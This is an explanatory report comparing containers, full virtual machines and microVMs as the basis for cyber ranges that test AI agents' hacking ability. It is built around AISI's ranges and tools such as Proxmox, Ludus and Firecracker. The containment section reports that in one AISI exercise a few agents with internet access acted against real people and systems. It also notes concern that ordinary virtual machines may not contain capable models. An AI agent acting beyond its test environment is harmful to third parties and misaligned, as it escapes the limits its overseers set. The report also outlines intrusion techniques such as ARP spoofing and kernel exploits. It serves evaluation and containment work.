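# Lightweight and hybrid virtualization in networks for testing AI cyberattack ability

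## What an intrusion range is and what its machines can run on

A cyber range is an isolated network of real running systems on which people or programs carry out attacks and evaluators score the result. Its machines have operating systems, user accounts, services and the configuration mistakes found on real machines, so an intruder who guesses a password on one of them can log in and look around. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, describes ranges as interactive representations of an organization's network, tools and applications, which may combine physical equipment with virtual parts.

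Armed forces, universities and companies used ranges to train people long before anyone put an AI system in one. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020) follows an earlier survey in separating simulation from emulation. In simulation, software only models how a network would respond. An emulated range is more expensive, but its performance is easier to validate. Every range compared below uses emulation. The review gives a testing environment for 15 ranges, ten of which used virtual machines.

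### Placing an agent in a range

An AI agent here is a language model run in a loop, in which the model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, has published many of the best-known results. AISI said in August 2026 that an agent in its range tests receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it without help over many steps.

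The model stays outside the isolated environment, and Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, sends the model's commands into it (AISI, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*). The environment can be a single machine for running shell commands or, for a cyber evaluation, can include other network hosts (AISI, *Sandboxing*). A companion package splits each test into two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the infrastructure it needs (AISI, *Inspect Cyber*). In principle, an evaluator could therefore keep the task and change the substrate, the technology on which the range's machines run, though it is harder to tell whether the task would remain the same.

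Zero Energy, which AISI built with the US security company SpecterOps, is a recent example. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network has three forests of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that most companies use to manage their Windows accounts and machines. The agent starts on a virtual machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with attack tools. It can reach the network but has no login for any forest. The agent's only objective is to recover the stored password hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain, which would give it control of the Windows systems there.

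AISI planted no route to that goal. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models still reached it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### How a range differs from a capture-the-flag task

Most earlier tests were capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs. Usually the player connects to a vulnerable server and has to find a secret string, the flag, hidden on it. Grading is trivial because a program only has to compare two strings. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why AISI was moving on from CTFs and listed what they leave out. Nearly all of them run on Linux servers. The most complex have a handful of containers on a flat network, where every container can reach every other and a quick port scan shows the player the whole network. They have few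 false trails and very little defensive monitoring. They also check only whether the player found the string, whereas a real intruder would have to get data out of the network or change how equipment behaves.

On a range, an agent has to work for a long time across many machines, exploring, backing out of dead ends, and using what it learned in one part of the network in another. AISI's range The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. A model's scores on ranges and CTFs can differ considerably. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level CTFs but finished The Last Ones in only three of ten attempts, completing 22 steps on average. Counting steps lets evaluators measure partial progress, which they could not do with a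 flag alone. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, later finished the same range, which spans four subnets, in one of ten attempts.

Ranges are also getting easier for agents. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports tests on professional and military-grade exercises with more than 20 hosts and several network segments. Its attacking agent took over the full domain in the exercises it tried. As agents get better at the parts of an intrusion that a range includes, it matters more which parts the range leaves out.

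### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. Every other program has to go through it to open a file, start a process or send a packet. Substrates differ mostly in how many kernels there are and whose they are.

A container is a group of processes that runs on the host's kernel but has its own view of files, processes and the network. Linux creates containers with two features. Namespaces determine what the processes can see. A process namespace gives them a process list that starts at number 1 and includes only the processes in the container, a mount namespace gives them a separate file tree, and a network namespace gives them separate interfaces, addresses and firewall rules. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and other resources the group can use. Docker is the most familiar tool for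 setting up containers. Kubernetes sets them up across many servers and schedules them in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network address. Because no second operating system has to start, a container is usually ready in about a second, and one server can hold hundreds.

A container runs on its host's kernel, even when its files come from a different Linux distribution. For example, a server running Ubuntu 24.04 with its standard 6.8 kernel can host a Debian 12 container. Inside the container, `cat /etc/os-release` prints "Debian" because it reads a text file that came with the container. But `uname -r`, which reports the kernel version, prints 6.8 and Ubuntu's build number. In a Debian 12 virtual machine on the same server, `uname -r` prints 6.1, the version that Debian 12 ships, because a virtual machine runs its own kernel.

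Containers share their host's kernel, so evaluators cannot give one container an old kernel and its neighbor a new one. Suppose an agent has an ordinary user's login on a container and tries a known kernel flaw to gain administrator rights. If the host has the patch, the attempt fails, however old the system the container is supposed to represent. If the host lacks the patch, the exploit may give the agent control of the host and every other "machine" running on it. A Linux kernel also cannot run Windows, so a range made only of Linux containers has no real Windows domain controller, the server that holds a domain's accounts.

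Virtual machines get around this by each running their own kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor runs virtual machines using the processor's virtualization features, and the one built into Linux is KVM. The guest kernel runs most of its instructions directly on the processor. When it tries to use a device, for example by writing to a disk controller's registers, the processor halts the guest and transfers control to the hypervisor. KVM handles some of these interruptions itself and passes others to a virtual machine monitor (VMM), an ordinary program on the host that creates one virtual machine and emulates its devices. In the disk example, the VMM emulates the controller by performing the equivalent operation on a host file, then lets the guest continue.

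QEMU, used as the VMM, can run a full virtual machine (full VM), which is an emulated computer with its own kernel, firmware and a broad set of virtual devices. Windows installs on it much as it would on a physical computer. But a full VM running a typical Windows server needs gigabytes of memory and a lot of disk space, and it can take a minute or more to boot.

This comparison is mostly about the options between these two. A microVM has its own kernel but very few virtual devices, so it starts fast and uses little memory. The VMMs Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor follow this design. Nested virtualization means running a hypervisor inside a virtual machine, which evaluators have to do if they want full VMs on most machines they can rent from a cloud provider. A mixed range puts containers or microVMs and full VMs on one emulated network. AISI switched to full VMs for its ranges.

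### Layer 2 and layer 3

Activity on a host depends on the kernel, while traffic between hosts depends on the emulated network. Engineers divide networking into numbered layers. Layer 2 uses hardware addresses to deliver data between machines on the same local segment. Layer 3 uses IP addresses and routers to deliver data from one segment to another.

Ethernet carries data in frames, the units of layer 2. A frame begins with the destination's and sender's hardware addresses, each 48 bits long, followed by a short code for the type of contents and then the contents, normally up to 1,500 bytes. An IP packet travels inside a frame. Each router the packet crosses takes it out of one frame and puts it in a new one, so hardware addresses are used only within the local segment.

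To send a packet to 10.0.0.9 on its own segment, a machine needs a hardware address to put on the frame, which it finds with the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP). It broadcasts a request for the address to every machine on the segment. The machine with that IP address replies with its hardware address, and the sender keeps the answer in a table for a while. ARP has no way to check who is replying. In ARP spoofing, an intruder on the segment sends false replies so that traffic meant for the file server or the router goes to the intruder's machine first.

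A switch connects the machines. It records the sender's address on each arriving frame, along with the port the frame came in on, and sends later frames for that address through that port only. If it has no record of a frame's destination address, it sends the frame out through every port except the one it arrived on. It does the same with broadcasts, which are frames addressed to every machine, and the set of machines that receive them is the broadcast domain. A multicast frame carries a group address, and the machines that have joined the group accept it.

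Windows networks have long made heavy use of multicast and broadcast. When a Windows computer cannot find a name through the normal directory service, it may use one of them to query other machines on its network segment, depending on its settings. An intruder who answers first can get the computer to attempt a login, then try to crack the password from that attempt or relay the attempt to another server. Human penetration testers routinely use this attack. It is impossible on a virtual network that forwards IP packets between addresses but never delivers a frame to a whole segment, even though websites, remote logins and file shares all work there. An agent that tried the attack on such a network would receive no queries, and an evaluator reading the log could easily blame the agent.

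Faults in an emulated network can also make an attack easier. In Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's configuration let the model forge connections that seemed to start inside the range. According to Zorz, the model could use these to reach protected internal services and the domain controllers directly from its Kali machine, without first taking over the outward-facing hosts. The same mistake could have happened on any substrate.

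### Six properties to check

A fidelity gap is a way a range behaves differently from the real network it stands for. Many gaps come from the scenario and would remain whatever the machines ran on. Zero Energy had no security staff watching for alarms, no real users and no cloud identity provider. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts. But one of Zero Energy's gaps came from how AISI ran the machines. According to Zorz, AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly under nested virtualization. One was Credential Guard, which shields login secrets from an intruder who controls the machine.

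The table lists each property that depends at least partly on the substrate, and an action by an intruder or evaluator that relies on it.

| Property | What a faithful range needs | What relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Own kernel | Each host runs its own kernel, in a version the evaluator picks | Using a kernel flaw to take over one host and no others |
| Other operating systems | Hosts can run Windows and, where the scenario needs them, firewalls or industrial systems | Attacking Active Directory |
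| Boot and persistence | A host starts up in the normal order, and changes to it survive a restart | Planting a program that comes back after a reboot |
| Defensive monitoring | Ordinary security software runs and records what it would on a real host | Avoiding detection, or failing to |
| Layer-2 behavior | ARP, broadcast and multicast work as they would on a physical switch | ARP spoofing, answering name queries |
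| Faithful reset | Every machine returns to the same working state after a run | Comparing one attempt with the next |

How much each of these matters depends on the test. Ghanem said that an agent's ability to avoid a monitoring system was probably the first thing he would want to check, so anyone who shares his view of the risk would rank the fourth row near the top. Persistence hardly matters in a test that ends when the agent steals a document from a web server.

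The need to reset a range between runs limits what evaluators can learn. In the exercise that AISI described in August, seven models made 122 runs on two ranges, and Ghanem speaks of hundreds or thousands of runs for automated tests in general. A container is easy to delete and recreate. A Windows domain is harder to reset because its machines share secrets with the domain controller and, by default, their clocks must agree to within five minutes for logins to work. If evaluators restore only one machine to last week's state, it may no longer be able to take part in the domain, and an agent could then fail to log in with a correct password because of a fault in the range.

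### Realism and containment

Evaluators have two separate reasons to move off containers. One is realism, which is the concern here and the subject of the table. The other is containment, which means keeping an agent that is attempting break-ins from getting into real systems. People often cite both reasons when arguing for a substrate.

AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to or damaging the computer running the test. Network isolation controls which outside systems it can reach, including the internet. The choice between containers and virtual machines mainly affects host isolation. In its toolkit, AISI offers Docker and Kubernetes for ordinary evaluations and recommends virtual machines, managed with Proxmox software, for high-risk ones.

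The other two axes need their own controls. The August exercise ran inside virtual machines that separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, but AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and reconsidered the evaluations' design before resuming. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends that testers limit an agent's permissions, rehearse emergency shutdowns, and not rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

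The host axis is also a concern, because by late 2026 evaluators could no longer assume that an ordinary virtual machine would contain a model with strong hacking skills. The security firm Trail of Bits gave this warning, and Schneier (2026) quoted it with approval in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

The two motives, realism and safety, can require different changes. Internet access made the attacker's position in AISI's exercise more realistic but made the exercise less safe. Wrapping each Linux container in its own virtual machine makes escape harder and gives every host a separate kernel, but it doesn't add a Windows domain to a range that lacks one.

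## The case for full virtual machines throughout

AISI moved to full VMs when it outgrew capture-the-flag tasks, and Ghanem explained why in a February 2025 talk. An easy alternative would have been to keep using containers, which Inspect already ran through Docker Compose and Kubernetes. AISI could then have divided the flat network into segments with a Kubernetes add-on that restricts which pods can connect to each other.

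The add-on Ghanem named was Cilium, which loads small programs into the host's Linux kernel to check each pod's traffic against a set of rules. If an evaluator writes a rule that lets a web server reach only a database, on one port, an agent scanning from the web server will find only that port. Such rules divide a container range into segments, but they don't give it a firewall that an intruder could attack. On a company network, the firewall is usually a machine with its own address, administrator login and software flaws, whereas with Cilium the host kernel drops the blocked packets.

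Ghanem mainly objected that even with such tools, AISI would have trouble running anything other than Linux and monitoring the network realistically. The team ran a hypervisor on large bare-metal servers, which are physical machines without a cloud provider's hypervisor. According to Ghanem, this gave AISI deep control over the network, a choice of almost any operating system, and a fairly safe way to run unpatched software.

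The plan Ghanem described, to "nest a bunch of virtual machines inside the hypervisor", is ordinary virtualization with one hypervisor on physical hardware. Strictly, virtualization is nested only when a VM runs its own hypervisor, which can happen on a bare-metal server too. For example, Credential Guard, one of the Windows protections that AISI switched off in Zero Energy, relies on Microsoft's hypervisor running inside Windows, so a Windows VM that uses it needs nested virtualization even if the evaluator owns the server.

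### Why not compromise?

Ghanem accepted that an evaluator could probably fix any one of these problems in a container task, for example by adding a monitor or decoy hosts. But a realistic range needs many things at once. Ghanem's list included firewalls between hosts, several operating systems, defensive tools set up as a company would have them, and a way to check whether an attack had a real effect, such as a change in an emulated industrial controller.

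The need for Windows hosts is a strong reason to use full VMs throughout. A range with a real Windows domain controller needs a full VM for it, so the team already has to maintain a hypervisor, disk images and a reset procedure. Running the Linux hosts as full VMs too adds no new system to maintain. Containers or microVMs would use less memory, but they would require a second kind of image, a second reset procedure and a network that connects them to the Windows VMs. Ghanem argued against containers and didn't discuss microVMs, but this reasoning applies to both.

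The memory for full virtual machines may also cost little compared with the people who build the ranges. Ghanem thought good ranges were rare partly because those who can build them are busy defending real networks. Software can generate ranges automatically from a set of vulnerabilities, but Ghanem said such tools tend to lose the coherent story of a real intrusion, in which a PDF on one machine might reveal how another part of the network is laid out. If specialists have to design each range as a whole, lighter virtualization saves little of their time.

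A compromise also requires the evaluator to predict which differences will matter. For example, an evaluator might run a file server as a container because the planned attack only needs its shared folders. An agent may instead try a kernel exploit there and fail for a reason unrelated to its skill. AISI planted no attack route in Zero Energy, so it had no planned attack on which to base such predictions. It gave a similar reason for building its sandboxing toolkit, saying that it is hard to know in advance which tools a model will need. This seems to me the best argument for full VMs, though its strength depends on how often agents try unplanned attacks.

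Monitoring also matters for training defenders. Ghanem wanted to use records of agents' behavior to teach them how to spot an AI intruder, and those lessons will transfer better if the range runs the security tools that defenders use. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise recommends going beyond passive vulnerable systems to environments with active defenders.

SpecterOps, which helped AISI design and build its ranges, makes a commercial case for large ranges in *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*. It argues that condensed tasks favor a model's short-term memory, while large networks demand long-term reasoning, which current models struggle with. The claim that models struggle has since weakened. AISI reported in 2026 that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model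 had solved before, in three of ten.

### Building a range on Proxmox

Proxmox VE, one of the tools Ghanem said AISI was exploring, is an open-source platform that runs on Debian Linux. It uses KVM for full VMs and can also run Linux containers beside them, as SonicWall's *SonicOS 8 NSv Getting Started Guide for Proxmox* explains. Portland State University's *Setting up a proxmox host* shows the basic steps through a teaching lab with three VMs: an Ubuntu server, a Kali machine for attacks, and a machine for the monitoring software Wazuh.

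The builder begins with templates, which are VMs that Proxmox copies but never runs. Portland State's script downloads ready-made Ubuntu and Kali disks, gives each template 4 GB of memory, and sets up logins. Proxmox also lets the builder choose the firmware and virtual motherboard layout, neither of which a container has.

Next, the builder clones the templates to make the range's machines. A full clone copies the whole disk. A linked clone keeps reading the template's disk and stores only its own changes, so it is quick to make and starts small. VirtRigaud's *Proxmox VE Provider* supports both kinds through Proxmox's programming interface. The Portland State lab creates its three machines with OpenTofu, which works from a written description of them.

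Virtual bridges, which are software switches, connect the VMs through their virtual network cards. Portland State uses two networks, one for downloading updates from the internet and one for attacks. The attack network has no physical port, gateway or automatic address assignment, so machines can use it only to reach each other. The instructions warn students never to bridge the two networks, because the separation keeps exploits off the real network.

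A larger range would have a bridge or virtual LAN for each department and a firewall VM with a network card connected to each one, so traffic between departments must pass through the firewall. Because the firewall is a full VM, the builder can install a commercial product on it, and SonicWall publishes a guide to doing this. An agent can find the firewall, probe it, and perhaps take it over.

Finally, the builder takes a snapshot of every machine. Portland State's students save one called "baseline" right after creating their VMs and return to it when they want a clean lab. A snapshot can include memory as well as the disk, so a restored machine resumes with its programs already running. According to Utah Tech University's *Proxmox*, the "raw" disk format is the fastest but doesn't support snapshots on its own. For a Windows domain, the evaluator should restore all the machines to the same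 moment and check their clocks before the next run.

Full VMs don't protect a range from its builder's shortcuts. Portland State has students turn off the password check for administrator commands on all three machines, because the setup software Ansible has trouble with Ubuntu 26.04's version of that check. This is harmless in a class, but if an evaluator left the check off in a range, an agent that got into the default account would immediately have full control of the machine, and its score might include credit for a step that took no skill.

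### Ludus and the Inspect plugin

Ludus automates most of this work. It runs on top of Proxmox and builds a whole range from one configuration file, using Packer to make the templates and Ansible to configure the machines. Users can still change anything by hand in Proxmox. The US cybersecurity agency CISA once hosted the code and archived its copy, *Ludus*, in March 2024.

Palmer and Chen's *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs* gives a worked example from the security company Elastic. In the configuration file, the entry for one domain controller specifies a Windows Server 2019 template, two processors, 4 GB of memory, a virtual LAN and the last part of an IP address. It also sets Ludus to run Sysprep, a Microsoft tool that gives a cloned Windows machine a fresh identity. The complete range combines Game of Active Directory, a deliberately vulnerable set of Windows domains, with a Linux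 machine that has a real backdoor installed.

The same file installs Elastic's security software on every VM. The software uses data from the kernel to record processes, files, network connections and changes to the Windows registry. Ghanem wanted similar monitoring and expected it to be difficult on containers. Palmer and Chen also install the software on the attacker's Kali machine, and they point out that a real defender could never do this.

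The backdoored machine in their range had to stay off the internet, but the security software had to send its records to Elastic's cloud service. They used Ludus's testing mode, in which a router VM blocks outbound traffic except to listed destinations. AISI is now adding similar controls to its cyber ranges, according to its *Incident Report* on the July 2026 exercise in which a few agents acted against real people and systems. The institute wrote that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

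Evaluators can connect such a range to an AI agent with AISI's Proxmox plugin for Inspect, part of the sandboxing toolkit that AISI released in August 2025. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* describes the plugin as a way to use VMs running in a Proxmox instance as Inspect sandboxes. It takes some setting up, because *inspect proxmox sandbox*, its entry in the standard Python package catalog, PyPI, is only a placeholder that directs users to the source code.

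Evaluators can also run full VMs without Proxmox. AISI lists its own plugin for VMs on Amazon's EC2 cloud service and one by Jason Gwartz for Vagrant, the other tool that Ghanem mentioned. Vagrant can control several hypervisors.

### What full virtual machines cost

Full virtual machines need a lot of memory. Ludus requires at least 32 GB of memory and 50 GB of disk space per range, plus 200 GB of disk for the templates. At that rate, a server with 512 GB of memory could hold at most 16 ranges, and running all 122 attempts from AISI's July exercise at once would take about 3.9 terabytes of memory. *GoibhniUWE* (2024) presents a container-based range, motivated by the complaint that ranges often require a lot of computing power.

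Fewer copies of a range can mean fewer runs, and range results already rest on few runs. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. An evaluator who could do ten times as many runs with lighter virtualization would get a much more precise estimate, though it might measure something less useful.

Full VMs also take longer to start and reset. Docker, which sells container software, estimates that a full VM takes 30 to 60 seconds to start and the lightest alternatives take less than a second. That difference matters for a five-minute task, but the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so even a ten-minute reset would add only about 1% to the run time.

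Full VMs also limit the choice of hardware. Ludus needs a host that can run a hypervisor, such as a physical server, one of Amazon's "metal" machines, or certain machines from Microsoft and Google. Ludus also tells users not to install Docker directly on the host because it interferes with networking. Managing Windows licenses is another chore, and only paying customers get Ludus's commands for it.

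Evaluators can avoid running a hypervisor by renting the range's machines as ordinary cloud VMs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supplied more than half of the virtual machines for Locked Shields 2026, an exercise for more than 4,000 human defenders. But the provider runs the hypervisor and the underlying network, so the evaluator loses some of the control that led AISI to use bare metal.

### What evaluators have said since 2025

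AISI has stayed with virtual machines. In *Incident Report*, AISI wrote that all 122 runs used "virtual machine sandboxing" and that no agent tried to break out of it. AISI's *Cybersecurity Engineer* job notice, for people able to start in spring 2026, lists experience with technologies such as Proxmox as an advantage.

The promised monitoring has taken longer. The job notice gives adding defensive telemetry and simulated users as an example of future work. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's acknowledgment that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and its plan to build defended ranges with endpoint detection and real-time incident response. The acknowledgment came more than a year after Ghanem gave realistic monitoring as a reason to reject containers. Full VMs made monitoring easier to add,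 but until it was added, the ranges had little advantage over containers in this respect.

Other evaluators have adopted AISI's tools without necessarily adopting full VMs. AISI said it had helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research use its sandbox plugins, but these include the Docker and Kubernetes ones. METR has built its own platform, Hawk, on top of Inspect. Hawk lets evaluators choose standard or strict isolation for each task and select a different runtime (the software that runs the sandbox) where they need one. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (June 2026) also advises matching containment to the risk of the work.

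## The case for microVMs: Firecracker and Kata Containers

The case for microVMs is that a Linux host in a range needs its own kernel but can do without most of the PC that a full VM emulates, including the firmware, graphics card and USB controller. An intruder who breaks into a Linux web server mostly works with its programs, files, accounts, network connections and kernel.

Dirty Pipe, a Linux kernel flaw that became public in 2022, lets an ordinary user overwrite files that they should only be able to read, which is enough to become administrator. Linux's developers fixed it in the 5.10 series with version 5.10.102. With microVMs, an evaluator can use a single server to run one host with kernel 5.10.101 and another with 5.10.102. An agent that tries the exploit should become administrator on the first host and fail on the second, regardless of the server's own kernel. With containers,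 the exploit would work on both hosts or on neither.

MicroVMs come from cloud computing. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explained in *Firecracker* that AWS had to run many customers' code on the same hardware, and that the traditional choice was between secure but heavy virtual machines and light but less secure containers. They wrote Firecracker, a new virtual machine monitor (VMM), to avoid that choice. According to a blog review of the paper, also titled *Firecracker* (2020), the first version of AWS Lambda, which runs short pieces of code on demand, put each customer's containers in a VM that no other customer used. Lambda functions can be as small as 128 MB, so a server with 1 TB of memory could hold about 8,000 of them, and even a small overhead on each adds up.

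Range builders have a milder version of this problem. AISI's July exercise had 122 attempts. Running that many at once, each on its own copy of a 20-host range, would require 2,440 machines.

### How Firecracker starts a machine

Like QEMU, Firecracker works with KVM, and each microVM has its own Firecracker process. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* shows how to start one. The operator launches the process, which opens a local socket and waits for commands. By default, the new machine has one virtual processor and 128 MiB of memory. The operator then sends one request with the location of a Linux kernel file on the host and another with the location of a disk image for the guest's root disk. Further requests can add network cards and more disks. Finally, the operator sends the `InstanceStart` command.

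On a physical PC, or a full VM that imitates one, the firmware finds a disk and loads a boot loader from it, and the boot loader loads the kernel. Firecracker skips the firmware and the boot loader. *How AWS Firecracker works* (2019) explains that this is possible because the boot loader needs the firmware's routines but the kernel doesn't. Firecracker follows Linux's published boot protocol, which specifies how a loader must lay out the kernel and its data in memory. It copies the kernel into the guest's memory, adds an initial stack and the kernel's command line, and starts the virtual processor at the kernel's first instruction. The kernel then mounts the root disk and runs `/sbin/init`, the first ordinary program, which starts all the others.

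The guest kernel has little hardware to set up when it boots. Firecracker's FAQ lists six emulated devices: a network card, a disk, a memory balloon that lets the host reclaim memory the guest isn't using, a channel called vsock for messages between guest and host, a serial console, and a keyboard controller used only to stop the machine. The first four follow virtio, a standard for devices that exist only in virtual machines. A virtio disk driver puts its requests in memory it shares with the VMM, so the VMM doesn't have to imitate the registers of a real disk controller.

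A short device list also keeps the program small. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in the slides for their conference talk, *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications*, that Firecracker has 96% fewer lines of code than QEMU. This helps with containment but not with realism. An agent that tries to escape from its microVM has less emulation code to attack, and if it succeeds, a companion program called the jailer confines the Firecracker process.

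In some respects the design makes a range less realistic. An agent with administrator rights can install a new kernel in the guest, but the guest will still start with the old one because the kernel file is on the host. According to AWS, Firecracker also has no power management for guests and treats a reboot command as an order to shut down. If the evaluator wants a guest to come back after a reboot, as a real server would, a program on the host has to start it again. Otherwise, an agent that plants a program in the guest and reboots to test it will lose access to the guest.

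### Choosing the guest kernel

Evaluators also have less choice of kernel than the Dirty Pipe example might suggest. When AWS released Firecracker, it warned that Firecracker could boot only relatively recent Linux kernels compiled with certain options. An older version of Firecracker's kernel policy lists 4.14 and 5.10 as the tested guest kernels, and according to the release notes, version 1.9 added official support for 6.1. Other kernels may work, but the project doesn't guarantee that they will.

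Old kernels make neglected networks hard to imitate in Firecracker. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, which came out in 2014 and still runs on some corporate servers, has a 3.10 kernel. An evaluator can install it in a full VM from the original disc image, but to run it in Firecracker, they would have to rebuild the kernel with the right options, and it still might not boot.

Rebuilding a kernel can also remove the flaw that the evaluator wants to test. AWS counts more than 1,000 compile options, and a kernel contains only the features its builder turned on. Suppose the planned attack uses a bug in the Linux packet filter, but the evaluator builds a small kernel without it. `uname -r` will still print a vulnerable version number, so the agent will reasonably try the exploit, which will fail. It is safer to start from the distribution's own options, add the ones Firecracker requires, and try the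 exploit by hand before any agent does.

### What the published figures cover

The Firecracker project advertises that a microVM boots in under 125 milliseconds and has a memory overhead of under 5 MiB, and that one host can create up to 150 microVMs a second.

The 125 milliseconds in Firecracker's specification run from the `InstanceStart` command to the start of `/sbin/init`, on a microVM with two processors, 256 MiB of memory and a kernel tuned for Firecracker. The figure excludes launching the Firecracker process, which typically takes about 12 milliseconds, and the requests that configure the machine. It also excludes everything after `/sbin/init` starts, including the startup of every service an intruder might attack. Agache and colleagues measured about 100 milliseconds, or 150 with the configuration requests. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper from AWS, gives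 about 200 milliseconds for Lambda's microVMs, including a few background programs and network setup. A database or mail server could easily need several seconds more, whatever it runs on.

The 5 MiB covers only Firecracker's own threads. The guest's memory is extra and far larger. Agache and colleagues measured the overhead of three VMMs at about 3 MB for Firecracker, 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU. In a range of 20 hosts with 256 MiB each, the guests need 5 GiB, to which Firecracker would add 60 MB and QEMU 2.6 GB, so Firecracker's saving is large. But if each host runs real business software and needs 2 GiB, the guests take 40 GiB and QEMU's overhead is only about 6% of that. Much of the saving that people credit to microVMs comes from running a small Linux system inside them, which would save memory under QEMU too.

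An evaluator can save more by allocating the guests more memory and processor time than the server has, since most hosts in a range sit idle while the agent works on one or two. AWS has tested Firecracker at up to 20 times the server's capacity and used up to 10 times in production. The method fails if many hosts get busy at once, for example when an agent cracks passwords on every machine it has taken over.

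The rate of 150 a second includes machines that have been created but are not yet ready for use. At that rate, a server with the 610 GiB of memory needed to give each machine 256 MiB could create all 2,440 machines in the example above in about 16 seconds.

Firecracker's disk access was slow in 2020. It handled about 13,000 small reads a second, or 52 MB/s, on hardware capable of more than 340,000. At that speed, an agent would need over three minutes to search 10 GB of files for passwords, which could exceed the time limit on a single command.

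Fast starts matter most when somebody is waiting. *Firecracker* (2021), a programmer's blog post, describes a website of debugging puzzles that gave each player a new virtual machine. Players needed to be able to do anything an administrator can, such as changing firewall rules or tracing the kernel. A rented cloud machine took about a minute to start and QEMU seemed to take at least 20 seconds, while Firecracker took less than a second.

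### Snapshots and what they duplicate

Firecracker can also save a running microVM and resume it later. According to Firecracker's documentation, a snapshot stores the guest's full memory and the state of its emulated hardware in separate files. The operator has to keep a separate copy of the disk image from the same moment, because the guest's memory includes a partial record of what is on the disk, and combining it with a later disk can corrupt the file system. To restore the microVM, a new Firecracker process loads the hardware state, connects the memory file and resumes the guest where it stopped. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* reports restores in as little as 4 milliseconds.

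An evaluator with a separate snapshot of each host can therefore reset a range very quickly. Restoring one snapshot as several hosts causes problems, though. An evaluator might do this to save time, for example by setting up one Linux file server and restoring its snapshot for each of three departments.

Random numbers are the most serious case. Many programs get one random seed from the kernel when they start and use a fixed formula to stretch it into a long sequence. Cloning a machine copies the seed in its memory, so all three file servers continue with the same sequence. They may issue the same login tokens or create the same encryption keys. Some common ciphers also require a number that is never reused with the same key, and cloned machines can reuse one even if the program has no bugs.

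Snapshots also weaken address randomization. Linux loads programs at randomly chosen addresses because many exploits need to know where a piece of code is, but a program restored from a snapshot keeps its old addresses. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that clones may share the same memory layout and so give an attacker information about each other. In a range, an agent that discovers an address on the first file server could use it on the other two without having to find it again. The address would also be the same in the next attempt. That makes no difference to an agent that starts fresh each time, but a model trained repeatedly on the range could learn the address, and its score would then overstate its skill.

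Linux can repair part of this. When Firecracker restores a snapshot, it writes a new 16-byte identifier into the guest's memory and notifies the guest, and Linux kernels from 5.18 on then reseed their random number generator. A host on the 5.10.101 kernel from the Dirty Pipe example is too old to do this. Even on a new kernel, this repairs only the kernel's own generator. According to FOSDEM's *#snapsafety*, the summary of a 2024 talk at an open-source software conference, programs with their own generators and other parts of the kernel still lack proper ways to adjust. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* had proposed that Linux erase marked pages of memory when it suspends a machine, so that a program would find its seed gone and fetch a new one, though every affected program or library would have to adopt the method.

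AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the current documentation for a service that starts microVMs this way, mostly leaves customers to handle copied state themselves. It advises them to create identifiers and secrets only after a machine has started, and the service provides a hook that runs their code at that point. An evaluator could use a similar script to handle each kind of copied state.

| Copied state | Effect in a range | What the script should do |
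|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | Several hosts claim the same address | Assign new addresses |
| Machine identifiers and login keys | Monitoring software confuses the hosts | Generate new ones |
| Random seeds | Hosts issue the same tokens | Restart the affected programs |
| Program addresses in memory | An address found on one host works on the others | Restart the affected programs |
| Clock | The host resumes with the time of the snapshot, and domain logins fail | Set the correct time |
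| Open network connections | The other end may no longer exist | Reconnect |

Restarting the programs loses some of the time the snapshot saved. It may be simpler to snapshot each host separately, so that no two machines in a run are copies, or to boot every host from its disk, which adds only a fraction of a second per microVM plus the time its services need. Full VMs cloned from a snapshot that includes memory have the same problems, but microVM users have more reason to clone this way because fast cloning is one of the technology's main attractions.

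### From a Kubernetes pod to a kernel

Firecracker starts virtual machines, but it doesn't unpack container images or decide which server a machine should run on. Kata Containers, an open-source project, handles this by running ordinary container images inside lightweight virtual machines and letting Kubernetes manage them as usual. It is a layer above the VMM and can use several, including QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker, which it packages along with a Linux kernel for the guests.

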